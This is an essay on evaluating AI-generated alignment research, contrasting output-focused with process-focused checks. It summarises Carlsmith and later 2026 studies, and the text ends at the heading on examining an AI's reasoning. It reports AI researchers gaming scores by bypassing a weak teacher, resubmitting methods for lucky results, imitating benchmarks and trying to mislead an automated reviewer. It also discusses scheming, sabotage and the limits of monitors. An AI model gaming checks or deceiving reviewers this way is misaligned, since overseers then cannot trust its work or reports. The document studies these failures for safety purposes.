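# Output-focused and process-focused evaluation of AI-generated alignment research

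## The question and Carlsmith's distinction

Alignment research is research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, including systems more capable than people. Until recently people did nearly all of it. AI systems now do a share, from proposing ideas to running the experiments, and whoever receives the results has to decide whether to rely on them. One way to decide is to examine the work itself, which is output-focused evaluation. Process-focused evaluation goes instead by what the evaluator knows of the person, AI or procedure behind the work. Both terms come from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set them out in April 2025 in a talk at the AI company Anthropic and in the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

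### Why use AI for alignment research

Carlsmith would rather have AI help with safety research so that it can keep up with advances in AI capabilities. AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help more. In the scenarios that worry him most, this loop runs fast while safety work still depends on human researchers, who are few and slow. They run out of time unless the safety problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back for a long time, and Carlsmith does not want to rely on either.

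By late 2026 the first loop was already turning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and according to Fortune (2026) the company's own AI, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its codebase. Volume of code is a poor measure of progress, though. The outside evaluator METR looked at progress more directly, with privileged access to the company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the central estimate: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement,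 in which AI systems build their own successors.)

The plan to use AI to help align AI is older than these figures. In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI just good enough and safe enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. A year later OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. Leike discussed this plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). By November 2026, frmsaul was describing AI help with safety research as the AI labs' main alignment strategy in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026). Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes automation as a way to let safety research keep pace, which is much the same reason Carlsmith gives.

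Carlsmith took over Leike's phrase for a more exact milestone. An alignment MVP, in his sense, is AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. It need not be a superintelligence, and people may still supervise it. (The point at which they no longer play a meaningful part, which he calls hand-off, is a further step.)

He argues for aiming at this milestone because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, so the MVP cannot be harder to build, and he thinks it is probably much easier. The MVP might be within reach even if people could not build the superintelligence unaided, and if they could, they could build the MVP first and have its help with the rest. However, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an online discussion of Leike's proposal, one participant pointed out that AI might be better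 at causing trouble than at alignment, and so become catastrophically risky before it had solved anything.

### Why automation depends on evaluation

Even if an AI is capable of research at that level, people may fail to get that research from it. The most alarming reason would be scheming, in which an AI deliberately and secretly works against its overseers in pursuit of its own goals or power. A schemer might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, applies the term to any agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, whereas Carlsmith's earlier definition covered only AIs that behave well in training to gain power later.

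Carlsmith first sets aside scheming, because an AI that isn't scheming can also do alignment research poorly. Alignment is a young field, with few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. Developers may also do too little of the tedious, task-specific work that automating anything requires. Carlsmith treats a third obstacle as potentially more fundamental, which is that people may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad.

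Evaluation matters for two reasons. Developers can train an AI directly on an evaluator's verdicts, so that it produces more of whatever the evaluator approved. Even if they don't, they use the verdicts to judge whether a change to the system improved its work and to decide what to try next. If the verdicts are wrong, they can't reliably tell which changes helped. Training on wrong verdicts can be worse, since it may reward the AI for exactly the qualities that misled the evaluator.

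Carlsmith lists three ways in which evaluation can fail with an AI that is not scheming, and says there are others. Sycophancy is producing content that plays to the evaluator's biases and blind spots, such as a paper that favours a reviewer's pet theory. Reward hacking is getting a good score by cheating the test instead of doing the task, for instance by bypassing the automatic tests on a piece of code. He acknowledges that these two blur into each other, but his working rule is that sycophancy operates through the content and reward hacking by some other route. Cluelessness is when evaluators look at the output and cannot tell what to think of it, which leaves them with no verdict to train on rather than a mistaken approval.

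Reward hacking has already turned up in AI-run alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), researchers had nine copies of Claude work on how to train a strong model using only the guidance of a much weaker one, a problem that could be scored automatically. On maths tasks, one copy found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer every time. On a task where the strong model had to predict whether code was correct, a copy realised it could run the code against some tests and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. But they had chosen a problem that was unusually easy to score, and Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

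Much the same failures affect AI work on capabilities, which Carlsmith finds somewhat reassuring because companies have strong commercial reasons to fix them. However, cheating in capabilities research may only ruin a training run, which the team can repeat, while cheating in the safety case for a dangerous system may lead to a disaster that leaves nobody able to try again.

One participant in the discussion of Leike's proposal used made-up numbers to illustrate the problem with choosing research by how good it looks. Suppose that, of all the texts of a certain length, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A system that picks at random among the promising-looking proposals then finds a correct one with probability 2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which in practice means never. To find one reliably, it needs another hundred bits of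 selection for correctness, which selecting harder for appearance cannot provide.

Another commenter objected that this kind of counting argument applies equally to human authors, yet it is only half true that nearly everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. The reply was that a human author has access to the thinking behind the proposal, and so can "trust the process, rather than just the output". If that is right, some of the missing bits of information come from knowing how the author arrived at the text.

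### Output and process

Carlsmith considers any process P that produces an output O, where someone wants to know whether O has a property X. An evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it looks at O, and process-focused to the extent that it looks at P.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a string theory textbook by several professors is broadly accurate and up to date. An output-focused evaluator reads the book and tries to understand its claims. A process-focused evaluator looks at evidence such as the professors' reputations and the peer review. People who could never follow the physics can still use the process-focused approach, but it leaves them exposed to any error that the professors and their reviewers share.

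The boundary is less obvious than the textbook makes it look. Carlsmith's earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, use a solar cell as an example. Measuring how much sunlight the cell turns into electricity is output-focused. Relying on the manufacturer's record is process-focused, and so is reasoning that the manufacturer would fear a lawsuit if it lied. An argument from the design ("they built it this way, on these principles, so it should work") is also mostly process-focused, even though it doesn't rely on the manufacturer's word.

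An independent auditor's verdict on the cell counts as output-focused, even though the buyer defers to the auditor, but a verdict from an auditor that the manufacturer funds and staffs does not. Carlsmith asks whether the auditor's trustworthiness is largely independent of the manufacturer's. The same question arises when one AI helps to review another's research (an approach known as scalable oversight), since a reviewer with the same faults as the author is more like the manufacturer's auditor than the independent one.

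Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic face a version of this problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning and have to rely partly on what they know about METR.

In practice people usually look at output and process together, often without noticing. In Carlsmith's example, a police investigator hears Bob's alibi for the night of a murder. The story is detailed and coherent, and the investigator concludes that Bob is probably telling the truth. That conclusion rests partly on the story and partly on the assumption that Bob could not make up a false story this good, though a superintelligence could.

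The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not Carlsmith's. Suppose the investigator starts at even odds that Bob is truthful, and that a truthful person gives a story this coherent 90% of the time and a human liar 10% of the time. Out of 100 truthful Bobs and 100 lying ones, 90 truthful Bobs and 10 liars tell such a story, so hearing it raises the investigator's belief that Bob is truthful from 50% to 90%. Now suppose that a lying Bob would be a superintelligence, which also manages such a story 90% of the time. The story then comes from 90 truthful Bobs and 90 liars, and the investigator's belief stays at 50%. The same alibi is weaker evidence in the second case because the process behind it is more capable of deceiving.

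The evidence weakens even if the investigator is not sure that Bob is so capable. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a lying Bob is superintelligent. Of 100 liars, 80 are ordinary and 8 of those tell the story, while 18 of the 20 superintelligent ones do. So 26 liars tell the story, compared with 90 truthful Bobs, and the investigator's belief that Bob is truthful reaches only about 78%.

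Knowledge of the process can also inform the investigator's judgment before Bob speaks. If the investigator had independent grounds for being 95% confident that a superintelligent Bob was honest, the alibi would leave that confidence at 95%, and all of it would rest on those grounds.

Carlsmith's third example concerns motive. A manager reviews an employee's code for bugs, and the review may be thorough enough to catch innocent mistakes but not bugs that the employee is trying to hide. The evaluation as a whole can still work if the manager can also judge whether this employee is likely to be hiding any. The review remains necessary because even a well-meaning employee can make mistakes.

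Carlsmith uses the example to argue that reviewers of automated alignment research don't have to be able to withstand a superintelligent schemer, as is often assumed. An alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, and it may not be a schemer at all. Review can therefore be less demanding, but only as far as people have reason to believe that the AI is not hiding anything. Carlsmith grants that such reasons may be harder to find for an AI than for a colleague. He looks for them in how an AI's behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they cannot, and in evidence about its internal reasoning.

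### How rare a pure check is

In a footnote, Carlsmith gives a possible example of an output that can be checked regardless of who produced it: the factors of a number that is the product of two primes. If someone asks for the factors of 3,233 and receives 53 and 61, multiplying them confirms the answer, even if it came from a liar or a superintelligence. Even for this example, he adds a proviso that the numbers be of reasonable size.

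The solar cell example, which Carlsmith returns to in the same footnote, does not qualify as pure output-focused evaluation. Engineers have tests for whether a solar cell works as intended, and these are enough for an ordinary cell. But unless they can rule out that an arbitrarily powerful adversary could build a cell that passes every test and still does not work as intended, they are also relying on the premise that a normal human company made the cell. The tests look like pure output-focused evaluation only because people ordinarily have no reason to doubt that premise.

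Most research is more like the solar cell than the factors. In his earlier notes, Carlsmith says even heavily output-focused checking of a superintelligence's work will probably need some process-focused support, to rule out faked data or tampering with the measuring instruments. He expects this to be easy in many cases. For example, if patients appear to have recovered from cancer, doctors can dismiss the idea that an AI has secretly replaced the patients with puppets.

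The distinction is therefore one of degree. Carlsmith observes that people who call alignment research hard to evaluate usually mean output-focused evaluation, and he often uses "evaluation" that way himself. But he expects the evaluation of AI-generated alignment research to combine both kinds, as most evaluation already does, and to rely more on the process wherever the output gives a weaker signal.

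## Checking the research itself

### Human review

The simplest way to check AI-generated research is for human experts to read it as they would read a colleague's paper. Carlsmith considers an argument that this should be nearly enough. The aim is an AI that works at the level of top human experts, and the field already uses human review to decide which work is at that level. Researchers also have to judge their own work as they produce it. And anyone who thinks people could eventually solve alignment without AI help assumes that people can recognise a solution.

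However, that assumption only covers research by people. Someone who reviews a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get the right answer, not just to get the paper past a reviewer. Reviewers rely on this evidence, like the manager in the code review example, even if they seldom think about it. A reviewer who lacks similar evidence about an AI has less reason to trust its paper after an equally careful reading, and has to catch more problems from the text alone.

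Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the alignment problem, gives the example of his own long dispute with another researcher, Paul Christiano. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that the effective altruism movement has argued for ten years about which of them to believe and still can't tell, even though he considers both of them honest. He doubts that the same people could verify alignment research by AIs, which he compares to "aliens who are possibly lying". His example is a problem for defenders of human review because it suggests that reviewers can fail to settle a dispute even when both sides argue in good faith.

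Carlsmith thinks this at least raises the question of who decides what counts as top-level work. He notes that one could ask the same about physics, where flat-earthers also dissent. The disputes may shrink as the field matures. But if they would persist even after far more research, some of the people making critical decisions could stay wrong about alignment no matter how much expert-level work they had. Carlsmith treats that as a worry about whether expert-level research is enough, separate from whether people can get it from an AI.

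In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a Redwood Research essay on letting AIs do virtually all of the safety work, Ryan Greenblatt mostly rejects the objection from disagreement. He names four people who disagree a great deal, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI risk. He thinks AIs with judgement comparable to any of the four would probably be good enough for a well-executed handover to carry "moderately low risk", though he grants that the risk might still be high in absolute terms. Poor judgement within that range would slow the work, perhaps by a factor of five. But he expects experiments to resolve many of the disagreements, and AI labour to be plentiful enough to pursue several approaches at once. Human researchers would face the same disputes, so the objection can only favour plans that avoid them, such as emulating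 human minds on computers.

Greenblatt's reply answers the question of whether an AI with an expert's judgement would do well enough. But Yudkowsky's point is that the audience may be unable to tell whether the AI has that judgement, and the reply mostly doesn't resolve that difficulty.

### AI help with review

Reviewers don't have to work unaided. Scalable oversight covers several ways of using AI to strengthen their judgement:

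- Decomposition splits a large question, such as whether a paper's conclusion follows from its data, into smaller ones that people or AIs can answer separately. AIs can eventually help with the splitting too.
- In a debate, AIs argue over a question that matters for the review, and a human judges the arguments.
- Imitation means training an AI on human verdicts until it can stand in for the reviewers, at much greater speed. It will presumably learn their blind spots as well.

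Carlsmith adds that developers can write the standards down as principles for an AI to follow. They can also use a lot of compute on a few verdicts, for instance by running a large team of AIs for a long time, and then train a less compute-intensive AI to reproduce those verdicts. That AI can help with the next round of review.

The limits of these methods are unknown. Carlsmith imagines a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judging a new piece of string theory. He doubts they could do it, even with the problem broken into many parts and AIs debating the relevant points for them. Many of the parts would still require some physics, and a flaw may lie in how the parts fit together. He expects that evaluating a paper one paragraph at a time will often be hard. He cites a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which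 splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than having one person do them.

Even professional string theorists might be unable to evaluate superhuman string theory, although Carlsmith thinks it would help a lot if AIs could imitate their judgements well. The gap between reviewers and the work they review is much smaller for an alignment MVP, whose reviewers would be closer to physicists reading other physicists' work.

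AI reviewers also have a weakness that the string theory example doesn't show. The forum user johnswentworth, in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, complains that a language model asked to summarise a paper tends to repeat the authors' summary. In his view that summary is often wrong, because the authors measured something useful but misunderstood what it was. A reviewer who relied on such a model would repeat the mistake.

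### What makes research easier to judge

How well a person or an AI can review research depends a lot on what there is to check it against. Carlsmith sorts research into three classes on this basis.

In the easiest class, which he calls "number go up", the main question is whether a precise measurement improved. His standard example is how well a language model predicts internet text. AI capabilities research has many such measurements, and alignment research has some, such as how often a model flatters its users, cheats on its tasks, or gives written reasoning that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

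In normal science, reviewers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted, whether the interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging such work, with clear progress and a lot of agreement among experts. He credits this to experiments, which keep correcting the ideas, and to formal methods, which let people check the mathematics, usually without a computer to verify the proof. Fields that lack one or the other seem to him harder to judge. Economists, for instance, often can't run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists struggle to resolve disputes between theories that make no testable predictions.

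Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. A sceptic can repeat the training. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps a model took to reach its answers, including one case where it worked backwards to a false answer. They then altered the relevant internal features to test their account of the causes. In both cases a reviewer still has to interpret the results, but can test competing interpretations with further experiments.

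Alignment research is in some ways easier to check than biology. Researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. The experiments often need less computing power than those in capabilities research, although that could change if, for example, ordinary pre-training turned out to produce schemers and researchers had to try many alternatives. Companies also want to automate other sciences, and Carlsmith expects some of the resulting methods for judging AI work to be useful for alignment. Those methods may arrive late, because a company in a hurry could automate capabilities research first and leave biology until its AIs are much more powerful.

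His concern is conceptual research, which reviewers can't settle by experiment or proof when they need a verdict, so they have to think about it and argue. His main examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he includes Nick Bostrom's early case for concern in 2014, attempts to define agency formally, Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its overall approach to safety, and the 2018 proposal for AI debate, which nobody could usefully test at the time. An argument that a particular AI is safe to deploy is also at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one assessment of the risk.

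Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can judge it, not how much insight went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it made predictions that others could test, so he does not count it as conceptual research.

Carlsmith considers the human record on conceptual questions weak, with widespread and persistent disagreements. Reviewers only need to recognise expert-level work, though, which is easier than finding the truth. Philosophers often agree that a paper is good while rejecting its conclusion. Carlsmith still finds the level of disagreement discouraging, but he suggests that conceptual work might be easier to automate in practice, since nobody has to wait for an experiment to finish.

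### Objections to the three classes

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, disputed this view. johnswentworth argued that normal science depends heavily on conceptual insight. He wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters after releasing them, and found that some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. He believes the lower figure came from people who measured how quickly the chemical cleared from the gap between cells and assumed this happened mainly through reabsorption, whereas he thinks most of it diffuses away.

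He then imagined a scientist called Emma, who accepts only what she can test. Emma repeats both measurements and gets the same two numbers. She concludes that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. She doesn't consider that one group was measuring something else, because that is a conceptual thought. He expects some empirical alignment papers to contain the same kind of error, and elsewhere he says he assumes this by default about all empirical machine learning papers.

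Carlsmith agreed that science involves a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that his classes concern how people judge a claim once they have it. If an AI suggested that reabsorption takes longer than clearing the gap, scientists could probably devise a test.

That works for a suggestion the AI actually makes. johnswentworth answered that he cares most about whether a paper is missing a key idea. He can usually confirm a gap that an AI reports, but if the AI replies that the paper looks good, he can't confirm that nothing is missing. He says he already runs into this when he shows a language model a seriously confused idea and the model doesn't mention the problem.

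Confirming an AI's reports of flaws does not help much, because it does not show how many flaws the AI missed. Suppose an AI reviews 100 papers, of which 50 have a serious gap. It finds the gap in 30 of them and passes the other 70 papers. People check the 30 reports and find that all of them are correct, yet 20 of the 70 papers it passed, or 29%, are flawed. If only 30 papers had been flawed, people would have seen the same 30 correct reports and 70 passes. They could estimate how much the AI misses by planting flaws in papers, but the estimate would only hold for flaws similar to the ones they thought to plant.

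Greenblatt suggested that, short of a guarantee, it might be enough for the AI to raise the considerations it knows about, or to be not much worse than human researchers at raising important ones. johnswentworth objected to plans that rest on an assumption nobody can verify, and said that heavy training by reward already leads models to game the reward. Carlsmith answered that capabilities researchers have the same problem when they want an AI to design a better language model. He was looking for ways in which alignment would be harder than other fields, and general pessimism about training applies to those fields too. johnswentworth roughly agreed with that comparison. It is only limited reassurance, though, because even if alignment is no worse off than other research, the comparison doesn't show that anyone can detect what the AI leaves out.

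Steven Byrnes, also replying in the thread, thought that the three classes were a distraction and that all that matters is how easy progress is to verify. In his account of science, a few people with good judgement work out the answer early from indirect hints, then collect more and more direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophy, he thought, has no such evidence to collect, so bad ideas survive and the people who hold them hire others like themselves. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but still wanted to consider what makes verification easy, and he ranked experiments and formal methods among the most important factors. The two positions are close, but Carlsmith's is more practical because it gives a reviewer something to look for before starting.

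Another commenter saw a difference between alignment and capabilities that might remain however much effort people made. Revenue, and later global production of chips and electricity, can eventually show whether capabilities have improved, but people can only assess alignment with judgement that may be faulty. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, and that society would then need laws or norms to slow it down. Carlsmith basically agreed, though he points out in his essay that such slow measures are difficult to train on because results arrive late and are few. Developers therefore have to rely on quicker and less reliable signals for capabilities too.

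### A test with a fixed score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a substantial test of the "number go up" class. AI researchers built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train misbehaviour out of small open models. They covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, leaking private information and following instructions hidden in data. Five copies worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, saw the score and tried again.

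Three to five benchmarks per failure supplied the score. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore get 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. Results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of only 0.4, and a method scores zero overall if there is just one benchmark it fails to improve. They also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, its mathematics or its ability to follow instructions.

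The scores rose on all ten failures, and in every case the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held when Petri, an automated auditing tool, tested the models in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Using several benchmarks mattered, because methods developed against only one did not generalise.

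For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The conditions favoured the AI, because the humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The 30 runs in which the AI started from a human idea and was free to change it may be a fairer test of human guidance. Those runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the AI chose its own direction.

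They also ran a test closer to how a company might use such a system. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought the early version's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was trying to raise the same Petri score used in this comparison, so the result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

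Some of the AI researchers cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%), some for more than one reason. In 26 cases, the AI had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data built to imitate a benchmark, and eight were attempts to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve each proposal. None of the 39 became a reported result, though one lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor was itself an AI and may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues add that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that other AI researchers might try harder.

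So even with a fixed score, the check was partly process-focused. Anyone who sees only the score could mistake a lucky resubmission for an improvement, and exposing it requires a record of what the AI did. The team had AI monitors read the code before each run and afterwards search the AI's actions and written reasoning for signs of cheating.

Anthropic's web version of the study describes the judge as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The paper's more cautious phrase, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", fits better because language models graded some of the answers, and people had to decide beforehand that each benchmark measured what it was supposed to. If a benchmark for deception really measures something else, an AI can spend 48 hours raising the score without making any model more honest. johnswentworth had the same worry about the neurotransmitter figures, and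 a higher score doesn't resolve it. The unseen benchmarks and the Petri audits make such a mistake less likely, but they are also proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

Chen and colleagues did not test the open-ended work that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and they say their results may not extend to it. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. An AI researcher studying failures that only show up over days of independent work would get far fewer attempts than it does with 30-minute experiments. Some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. For those, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI from the record of earlier failures.

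## Vetting the AI that produced the research

Some alignment research has no benchmark, and experts can read it closely and still not know whether it is right. They then have to decide how far to trust the AI that wrote it. Most of what they know about that AI comes from other work that people could check. Carlsmith therefore treats process-focused evaluation as a problem of generalisation, meaning how an AI's behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

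### From easy problems to hard ones

Carlsmith's example uses physics problems at three levels of difficulty. People can mark answers at levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3.

1. Developers train an AI on level 1 problems, using marks they trust.
2. They test it on level 2 problems, which were not part of its training. Since they can mark these too, they learn whether its ability carries over to harder problems.
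3. If it does, they take this as evidence that the AI's level 3 answers will also be good.

The last step assumes that going from level 2 to level 3 is like going from level 1 to level 2, but at level 3 people can no longer mark the answers. One AI might learn to give correct answers, and another to give answers that markers accept. If the marking is accurate, both do equally well at levels 1 and 2. They perform differently only at level 3, where a wrong answer can still convince people. The level 2 test therefore can't distinguish them, though it does rule out cruder failures, such as an AI that only learned tricks for easy problems.

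Developers can partly get around this by creating an artificial level 3. To test scalable oversight, Carlsmith suggests having physicists who don't know string theory use an AI to try to reproduce recent string theory results that developers kept out of its training data. The physicists can't judge the AI's work, but string theorists already know the answers. Anthropic gave its nine copies of Claude a problem with the same structure, which was to train a strong model using guidance from a much weaker one.

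Conceptual alignment research is harder to imitate in this way because it may differ from empirical work in kind, not just in difficulty. Carlsmith suggests some conceptual tasks with known answers. Researchers could have AIs forecast events that happened after their training data ends, or plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people can find them with AI help. Success on these tasks would be better evidence about conceptual research than success in physics, although the tasks would still differ considerably from that research.

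### Copying a trusted researcher

Carlsmith's other behavioural route is to train an AI on the existing work of a top alignment researcher, whom he calls Bob, until it reliably produces work as good as Bob's. If developers could trust it to keep acting like Bob on questions where they can't check the answers, they would have an alignment MVP.

He considers it a very open question whether this can work. Developers can't train on Bob's thoughts, only on what he wrote down, and he may not have written enough. Experiments could provide some evidence, for example by holding back Bob's most recent papers from training and checking whether the AI approaches the same problems the way he did. But that would still be a level 2 test, because someone has to compare the AI's work with Bob's.

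### Studying behaviour on a large scale

In a later 2025 essay on giving AIs safe motivations, Carlsmith argues that developers could learn a great deal from an AI's behaviour even if its internal workings stayed opaque. People mostly understand each other this way. Psychologists' experiments on humans are slow, expensive and limited by ethics, whereas developers can quickly put an AI in a vast number of situations. If it blackmails someone, they can vary the details of the situation until they find the cause. Carlsmith imagines a button that developers could press after each change to an AI's training to get a summary of its behaviour across every situation people can safely test. He expects testing on this scale to take far more labour than humans can supply, so AIs would have to do much of it.

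The essay is mainly about situations that are too dangerous to test, but the inference has the same form as in the physics example. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has never met fans of the Miami Dolphins football team. Its developers have trained it not to press a button that would give it more computing power. When they test it with fans of three other teams left out of training, it still doesn't press the button. It will probably do the same with Dolphins fans, since there is no reason to expect them to make a difference. Carlsmith is much less confident about the move from safe to dangerous situations, which might introduce something that no safe test contains. Anyone relying on an AI's unchecked research similarly needs to ask what else is new about the task, besides that nobody can check it.

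He also worries that developers may not notice when their ability to evaluate an AI starts to fail. In the physics example, everyone knows where level 2 ends. But if developers marked level 3 answers, wrongly believing they could judge them, they might reward convincing mistakes and then count the good marks as evidence that the AI generalises well.

### Training an AI to seek the truth

Joshua Clymer's plan for relying on AI research, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), depends on this kind of generalisation. The plan responds to the worry that people who train an AI to do research they can't do themselves will teach it their own bad opinions. Clymer thinks graders need to recognise when an AI is improving its opinions, for instance by updating sensibly on evidence and identifying the important uncertainties, but don't need to start with the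 right opinions themselves.

Graders might still reward an AI for agreeing with them, so Clymer would choose questions on which they have no preconceptions. He prefers "how will student loan policies affect university enrollment?" to "should guns be legalized?" Developers would train several AIs under slightly different conditions and use them as a panel of advisers. Asked whether to deploy a new model, the panel would do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give an answer.

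Before relying on the panel, developers would have to validate the training. One of Clymer's tests is to withhold all post-2020 data, then see whether the AIs forecast later events better than people can and discover key results in major research fields. Developers could run the same test with alignment research from 2020 to 2025. Carlsmith notes that training a separate model on older data is much more expensive than testing an existing model on events after its usual cut-off.

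These tests show whether an AI can find the truth, but not whether it will report it. Clymer gives the example of an AI that knows more than anyone about the minimum wage but tells politicians what they want to hear. He therefore sets two conditions:

- The AIs must not be "egregiously misaligned" at the start. By this he means that they mostly do their work in earnest, as human researchers do, and are no more sycophantic than the people they replace. An AI that is already thinking about how to maximise its score or gain power would not qualify.
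- They must stay that way as their research becomes more complex. Clymer suggests that a varied group of AIs could monitor each other for signs of misalignment, although he expects them to come up with better methods.

He doesn't claim that training for truth-seeking will bring this about. Developers would need other research to rule out serious misalignment, and he thinks that research should be the main focus of AI safety work.

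One commenter objected that an AI trained to look as though it updates its beliefs well will produce work that looks that way, and that it takes time and expertise to tell whether the AI actually does. Choosing neutral questions reduces the grader's bias but doesn't help the grader spot subtle errors.

The same commenter thought that many AIs would fall somewhere between earnest and conniving, perhaps with no settled goals, and that a group of them would not keep each other on course. Clymer replied that humans have similar failings, yet their institutions have often corrected themselves. The commenter answered that people are familiar with how humans change, such as the lawyer who gives up law to become a monk, but have no comparable experience with AIs. This is a serious problem for Clymer's second condition, because developers can test the AIs at the start, but the condition also has to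 hold later, when the AIs are doing research that developers can't check.

### Research judgement on tasks with a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AIs design experiments and interpret the results. The AI being tested described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the code. This kept programming skill out of the comparison. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

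Their main measure is a compute multiplier:

expert's computing time to reach a score / AI's computing time to reach the same score

An AI that reaches a score in 20 hours when the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This estimate covers seven tasks because the model refused the eighth. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

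The efficiency multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

The transcripts also showed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether the result held up. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. A reliable score will eventually expose many of the mistakes that result from not repeating experiments, but in work without one, an AI with this habit could base a whole argument on random variation.

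Jaffe and Sherburn partly simulated unscorable work by hiding the score on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIs because the human experts could see their scores. In almost every run, the AIs built their own tests to replace the missing score, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. So AIs may become much less efficient when they have to work out for themselves what counts as success.

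Jaffe and Sherburn could measure the drop because even these four tasks had a score. The tasks did not test whether an AI can choose a problem worth solving. An AI reviewer classified 540 of the AIs' submissions by novelty and found none with a component new to the literature, although the human experts' submissions had none either.

Another benchmark from 2026, Anthropic's TASTE, tests judgement that can't be scored automatically. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for empirical safety research, and the AI must pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it is unknown whether the preferred ones would have produced better research. Still, Fable 5's result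 is a reason not to assume that an AI which beats experts on automatically scored tasks also has an expert's judgement about safety research.

### Looking at the AI's reasoning

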